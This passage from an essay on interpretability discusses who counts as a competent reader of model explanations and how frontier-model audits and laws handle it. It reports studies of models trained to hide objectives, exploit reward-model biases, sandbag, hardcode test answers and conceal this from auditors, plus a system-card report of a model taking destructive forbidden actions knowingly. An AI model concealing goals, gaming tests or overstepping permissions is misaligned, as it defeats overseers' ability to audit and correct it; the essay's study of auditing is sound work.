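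The office does not appear to have adopted a machine standard since then. In Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, officials said that they were watching the case law and that the office's own AI tools apply the conventional skilled-person standard. USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* lists November 2025 guidance that applies the same inventorship test whether or not the inventor used AI, but inventorship is a separate question from who the skilled person is. The guidance binds only examiners, as IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) notes, so the courts could still disagree.

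European appeal boards have considered chatbot answers as evidence. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1193/23* (2025), the owner of a patent on spinning machines read out ChatGPT's answers about the meaning of words in the patent claim, such as the difference between "checking" and "monitoring". The board called the answers irrelevant because the question was how the skilled person would understand the words. It said a chatbot's answer cannot be assumed to reflect that understanding, because users do not know what data the chatbot learned from, the answer can depend on the exact wording of the question, and it may not reflect what the field understood at the relevant time. The board suggested using technical literature instead. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* describes a similar ruling in a second case, and a third case in which the board wanted independent sources for an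 answer from Microsoft Copilot.

These decisions do not settle whether the skilled person has AI tools when a board considers inventive step. In its commentary *AI and inventive step* (August 2026), the law firm Carpmaels & Ransford considers it unclear whether AI is yet a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. It also suggests that inventors may benefit from using in-house AI, because the skilled person would not routinely have it. Similarly, an AI company's interpretability team might find things that nobody else could have predicted, simply because it had a better model.

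epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach* objects that using a real model's output as evidence of obviousness would mix a legal fiction with an experiment. The objection has little force in interpretability, where researchers can run experiments on readers and have no statute to interpret. The board's three complaints are more relevant, but a journal could deal with most of them. It could name the exact version of the AI reader, publish the instructions and try several wordings. Dates would be harder. A model trained after the Dallas paper came out may have learned the finding from it, so a journal that wanted to measure what the paper added would need a reader trained earlier.

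### Labels that one model writes and another tests

Interpretability researchers have used AI readers since at least May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Their method, simulation scoring, also works for features:

1. One model, the explainer, sees texts marked with the neuron's activity at each token and writes a short label.
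2. Another model, the simulator, sees only the label and some new texts. It predicts the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers run the original model on the same texts and record the neuron's actual activity.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

The correlation is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

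where aₜ is the actual activity at token t, sₜ is the predicted activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Here is an invented example for a Texas feature, in which each word is one token:

| | The | capital | of | Texas | is | Austin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
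| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from the label "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from the label "places" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |

The label "Texas" gets a perfect score although its predictions are too high, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. The label "places" is far too broad but scores almost as well. The feature is inactive on a second sentence, "The capital of France is Paris". The simulator with the label "places" wrongly predicts 10 for both "France" and "Paris", and its score over the two sentences falls to 0.59, while the simulator with the label "Texas" still scores 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a label is good unless the test includes texts on which a bad label would lead to wrong predictions.

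Bills and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8, but most labels scored poorly. Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles their labels implied.

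A more recent result raises doubts about automated scores in general. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The features got automated scores similar to those of features from properly trained models. The labels can still be true, because even a random network can contain something that responds to a particular word, and a simulator can predict that response from a good label. But a high score cannot show that the feature is part of anything the model learned to do. To show that, researchers need interventions, or at least a comparison with a scrambled model, as in the earlier work on saliency maps.

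AI readers can also succeed where people do not. In the Diplomacy study by Yan and colleagues, most descriptions based on groups of features helped AI judges, but results for human volunteers were much more mixed. A label may even work as a private code, if the explainer and the simulator both associate a phrase with texts that a person would not. Researchers could check for this by rewording the label without changing its meaning. If the score then drops sharply, the simulator was probably relying on something other than what the label means to people.

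### Agents that test explanations

A simulator only reads a label, but in 2026 researchers also used AI agents that re-ran published interpretability studies and designed their own tests of claims. Such an agent is much closer to a skilled reader because it can use tools and intervene on a model. A journal could give one the Dallas paper, an open model and a fixed amount of computing, and ask it to swap Texas for another state.

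The journal could also run the agent 100 times, which it could never do with a human reader. If the agent succeeded 60 times, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 50% to 69%. But these runs would not be equivalent to testing 100 different researchers, because an agent that habitually misreads a certain kind of diagram will probably do so in most of them. The interval does not account for such repeated errors. Results from several agents by different developers would be more informative.

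The journal would also need to run the agent without the paper. If the agent still succeeded 58 times out of 100, the paper added little for this reader. As agents improve, they will need fewer papers to reproduce such results, much as Abbott expects fewer inventions to be patentable. But even when a capable agent could have found an explanation itself, the paper may be the only way for a person to learn it, or may save a lot of computing.

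### A proof checked within a day

Mathematicians can already establish that an argument is correct before anyone understands it well. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, followed the next day. OpenAI released both versions on 26 October, according to its article *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

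Lean checks every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody needs to follow the proof to know that it is valid. People do need to check that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Even after Lean has checked the proof, mathematicians will want to know which idea made it work and whether that idea helps with other problems, which may take months to find out.

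This comparison partly supports the ontic view, because it shows that a result can be correct without being understood. But Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from axioms, whereas the claim that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas is about what happens inside a particular trained model, and researchers have to test it by experiment. The closest counterpart to a Lean proof is a proof that covers an exactly defined set of inputs.

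Mathematicians also understand what the models proved, even if they cannot yet follow the proof. But people might not understand even the claims in an AI-written explanation of a model.

### An explanation that only an AI can use

Suppose an AI system studies an open model and writes a long file about it in its own notation. A second AI system reads the file, then predicts without error the model's answers to 10,000 new prompts and how interventions change those answers. Many people try to understand the file, but none of them succeed.

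The file might just be the model's weights in another form, which the second system could use, with enough computing power, to run the model and predict its behavior perfectly. To rule this out, the test should require the file to be much shorter than the weights and the second system to use far less computing power than the model. The second system should also do much worse both without the file and with a sham file of the same length.

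If the file passes these tests, there is a good case for calling it an adequate explanation. It would be hard to explain the second system's success unless the file captured something real about how the model works. The system also seems to meet de Regt's criterion for intelligibility, because it recognises the consequences of the account without doing the full calculation. People could benefit from the file too. For example, an engineer could ask the system which prompts will make the model invent a source, then run them to check.

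Opponents can reply that the engineer has to know what to ask, and few people would have thought to ask how CLIP handles labelled apples. The AI system could volunteer warnings, but then people would depend on its judgment about which of millions of possible predictions matter.

An AI reader may also share the flaws of the model it explains, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data. If the model has learned to treat a misleading kind of answer as honest, the reader may have learned this too. The reader might even hide a fault deliberately if its training gave it a reason to protect models like itself.

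The usual reply is that anyone can test the reader's predictions, whatever its flaws or motives. This reply is strong when a simple check can settle the matter. If the reader predicts "Austin" and the model answers "Sacramento", the prediction is wrong. The reply is much weaker when another AI system has to judge the answer. Suppose the reader predicts that a customer-service model will be honest, and an AI grader assesses the model's answers. If the reader and the grader both overlook a kind of deception that occurs in 2% of answers, the predictions will match the grades and the reader will appear to have made no errors.

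People can catch this by grading some answers themselves, if they can recognise the deception. If it occurs in 2% of answers, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples. With 500 answers, the chance is about 1 in 24,000. But random samples are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, and an AI reader with the same fault is unlikely to suggest testing those circumstances.

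Whether the file is adequate therefore depends on the task. If the task is to find prompts that are likely to cause mistakes, and people can check the results, it hardly matters that only an AI system can read the file. If somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough for a hospital, the file alone is not adequate, because that person can neither question its reasoning nor see what it leaves out. The AI system could translate parts of the file into language that people understand, and people could then use the translation to make predictions. If those predictions were correct, they would be good evidence for the translated parts, but not for the rest.

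For most interpretability papers, it would be better to follow Abbott's third step than the fifth, and define the skilled reader as a person with the AI tools that researchers commonly use. A journal could report separately what an AI system can do with the explanation without a person's help. The journal should name the version of each tool, because a researcher with a newer agent may succeed with a paper that leaves out half the steps.

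## Audits of frontier models and the competence of auditors

When researchers publish an explanation of an open model, anyone with the right skills and tools can check it, and a rival may have good reason to. But very few people can see the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Everyone else has to rely on appointed readers, so the public needs to know what those readers could examine and whether they had any reason to look for faults.

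### Who has a reason to find fault

A patent usually has several readers with different interests, and they all read the same published document. The table compares these readers with the people who check frontier models.

| Reader | Reason to find fault | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Professional duty, with little personal stake | The examiner must show that a refusal is more likely right than wrong |
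| A competitor's expert | Strong, because the competitor wants the patent to fall | The competitor must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence |
| Court | None beyond its duty to decide correctly | It decides whether the others have proved their case |
| The AI developer's own staff | Mixed, since they want a safe model but their employer wants to release it | They answer to management, unless a law makes the developer justify its decision |
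| Evaluator under contract | Mixed, since a reputation for rigour helps but so does the next contract | The contract decides |
| State institute | Public duty, though it may need developers' goodwill to get access | It depends on the institute's legal powers |

Nobody who examines frontier models has quite the motive that Sanofi had when it challenged Amgen's patents. A rival AI company might, but no developer would willingly give a rival access to its weights. Somebody would have to create the motive, for example by paying evaluators a bonus for each serious fault that an independent panel confirms.

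The burden of proof also needs to differ from patent law's. A granted US patent is presumed valid, so anyone challenging it must prove otherwise. If regulators treated a developer's safety claims the same way, outsiders would have to disprove them without seeing the evidence. It seems fairer to put the burden on the developer, which has the model and the records. The developer can reasonably reply that nobody can prove a model has no faults, so regulators should ask it to prove only the specific claims it makes.

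### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault deliberately hidden in a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

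The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with another game from 2025, in which input-output access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

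The game is good evidence that skilled people with generous access can find a hidden objective, but much weaker evidence about which kind of access they need. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the lack of either could explain its failure. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. Searching the training data also gave the other teams an advantage unrelated to interpretability, because they could find the documents about reward models there.

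The finding that three out of four teams succeeded therefore applies to those particular teams, with the tools, access and time they had. It does not show that auditors in general can find hidden objectives, or that this model was easy to audit.

### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Researchers can't easily repeat a game with human teams, because the players learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, and gave it many more models to examine. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another invents citations about AI safety.

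Models were trained to show each behaviour in two ways, either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They were then trained not to confess, again using two methods, which gave 56 models in all. The stricter method penalised confessions as well as rewarding concealment.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

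| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the model's answers must follow | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
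| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use internals helped somewhat on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stricter training against confession. Sparse autoencoders offered little benefit overall, but with them the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without them and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

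The reader here was very different from the readers in the game at Anthropic, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The agent had no training data to search, and it often used its tools badly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers to the tests. The agent saw autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a strong hint, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Like the laser builders whom Collins studied, it had the right equipment but lacked the knack of using it. An experienced researcher, or a more capable agent, might have followed up the hint.

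A tool can also change which faults an auditor finds. With Petri's summaries, the agent found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it found hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Two auditors with different tools may therefore find more faults than one auditor who repeats the same audit.

The success rates probably overstate how often real audits would succeed. The agent was not penalized for its nine or ten wrong guesses, whereas a human auditor who made nine false accusations would soon lose credibility. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely.

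Success rates matter most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and an auditor who never raises false alarms reports none. If the auditor would have caught such a fault 58% of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If the detection rate is 22.2%, the average across tools for the hardest type of model in the benchmark, the chance falls only to about 8%. Because a clean report is weaker evidence when the auditor misses more faults, an audit report should include evidence of how often the auditor finds faults that are there.

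### Two claims from system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Based on its interpretability work, the company added that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

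Anyone who can use the model could check the first part by giving it risky tasks and watching what it does. The second part is a conclusion about the model's internals. To judge it, a reader would need to know which internal activity the researchers took as a sign of awareness, how many actions they examined, how they chose them, and whether the same activity appears when the model does something similar with permission. With those details, an outsider could judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but would still have to trust Anthropic to have reported it correctly.

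Another claim from 2026 concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked for signs in the model's activity that it recognised a test, even when it didn't mention this in its output. The researchers then suppressed that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed. This claim is easier to test because the intervention has a measurable result. A reader would want to see the rate of bad behaviour before and after, and the effect of an equally strong change in a random direction. Without the random change for comparison, any difference in behaviour might come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from suppressing that particular activity.

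A reader is more likely to catch an error when an outside evaluator publishes a separate report. According to the changelog of its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by the outside group Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of the group's report. If the developer is the only source for a claim about a model's internals, readers have nothing to compare it with.

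### What the law asks of auditors and disclosures

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. They must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, but they don't have to use any particular kind of auditor. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

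In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's law doesn't require anyone to verify a company's commitments, or require those commitments to be sufficient. The group considered New York's bill an improvement because it would have required reasonable safety protocols. Legislators later replaced that version with one much closer to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does require developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", and it lets a state office add reporting requirements.

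Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has the most exact rules about readers.

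| Rules | Competence of outside readers | Their access | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not defined | Not defined | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not defined | Not defined | A framework described "in detail" and summaries of risk assessments |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A list of what the audit report must contain, with a redacted copy for the public |
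| EU code of practice | Significant expertise in the risk and technical skill in evaluating models | "Adequate" access, including to internal activity where appropriate | A detailed justification, relevant results and random samples for the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |

Illinois defines an auditor's competence fairly loosely. An auditing firm must have worked with people who understand frontier model safety, but the law doesn't specify what those people must be able to do. The audit only determines whether the developer complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, so a developer with a poor framework could pass by following it. However, the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that the audit therefore covers false interpretability claims about such risk, though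 the section excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU code comes closest to describing a skilled reader. Its examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams include a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and developers should provide enough computing power and engineering support. Results count as reproducible if "other researchers and engineers" can validate, reproduce or improve on them. This is close to enablement, but it applies to model evaluations, and the code has no equivalent rule for mechanistic explanations.

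The code still leaves much to the developer's judgment, such as what access is "adequate". A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Five samples have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of outputs, so the office can and should ask for more samples.

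### A specimen standard

None of these rules specifies what a reader must be able to do with a developer's claim about its model's internals. The following is a possible standard for such claims, meant only as a starting point. Its figures of three years and 20 days come from the EU code.

- Reader: a team with no financial interest in the developer. One member has three years' experience of intervening on language models, and another knows the kind of work the claim is about. They have the AI tools that researchers commonly use, in named versions.
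- Access: the exact version of the model, its internal activity and the means to change it, the features behind the claim, and full records from which the team can draw its own samples.
- Task: predict when the internal activity will appear in new cases that the team chooses, repeat any reported interventions, and test at least one rival explanation.
- Effort: 20 working days, with a computing budget fixed in advance and no need to invent a new method.
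- Scope: the claim covers only the model version and the kinds of case that the team sampled, and gives rates instead of words such as "sometimes".

The team would publish its result whether the claim passed or failed. Otherwise a developer could commission several checks and mention only the favourable ones.

### Testing a claim about awareness

The standard would first require a more precise claim about Mythos 5. "Aware" could mean many things, including some that no experiment on features could establish. A testable version is that when the model takes a forbidden action, it has internal activity that distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones. To support the words "while it engages in them", this activity must occur during the action, because activity that appears only afterward might just reflect the model reading what it has done.

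The team would draw destructive actions at random from the records. If it drew 60 and found the activity in 54, the rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. If Anthropic's researchers had instead picked the clearest incidents, finding the activity in 54 out of 60 would be weak evidence about the rest.

The most plausible rival explanation is that the activity responds to destruction in general, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. To test this, the team could give the model 100 tasks in which it deletes a folder, with the user's permission in half of them. These results are invented:

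| What the activity tracks | Present when deletion is forbidden | Present when deletion is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of permission | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Deletion itself | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

The difference would matter to anyone building an alarm based on this activity. In the first case, the alarm would catch most forbidden deletions and rarely interrupt permitted ones. In the second, it would go off so often during ordinary work that somebody would disable it. Someone who looked only at the forbidden deletions could not tell the two cases apart.

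If the claim passed, Anthropic could report finding activity that tracks a lack of permission in 54 of 60 randomly chosen destructive actions. This is less striking than the original sentence, but another team could check it. To show that the activity influences what the model does, the researchers would also have to suppress or strengthen it and measure how often the model goes ahead with the action.

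### Secrecy, security, cost and capture

Developers can fairly object that auditors might reveal trade secrets. Illinois lets developers require that auditors work on their premises, and lets them restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the auditor's notes and samples on the developer's premises, where a second expert could examine them in a dispute. Illinois already makes developers keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it.

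Security is a more serious worry, since stolen weights can't be recalled. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, still consider access to internals important for uncovering hidden risks, and look for secure ways to provide it. The specimen standard doesn't require anyone to remove a copy of the weights. The team could submit its experiments to a machine that the developer controls, much as outsiders might use a deposited model. This still carries some risk because each new user and interface gives attackers another way in. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) matches types of access to their risks, and acknowledges that its lists of risks and controls are incomplete. If the risk is too great, the developer can keep the model closed and make a weaker claim.

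The direct cost of such a check seems modest for the largest companies. Three people working for 20 days at an assumed $2,000 a day each would cost $120,000. That is about 0.02% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which all three state laws treat a developer as large. Computing and any delay to the release could cost much more, so regulators should reserve the full check for claims that support an important decision.

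A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. When the EU code came out in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit more aggressively. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted experts from leading AI companies although it had no regulation to enforce. Those recruits have rare skills, but they may also keep their former employers' assumptions about which tests matter.

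Money can also lead to capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer, and developers can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if each fee is fixed. A state agency could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fees itself. The agency might become too close to the industry, but it would not depend on any one developer for its next contract.

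An auditor's approval could depend on an auditing game. The agency would give each candidate several models, only some with planted faults, and record the faults they found and their false alarms. Opponents of the Illinois law complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without recognised standards, and these results would partly answer that complaint. The agency could also help expose competent but lenient auditors by occasionally slipping a model with a planted fault into their ordinary work. It would need new faults each time, because candidates could study published ones such as those in AuditBench. A good score would still be only indirect evidence that an auditor can find faults that nobody planted.
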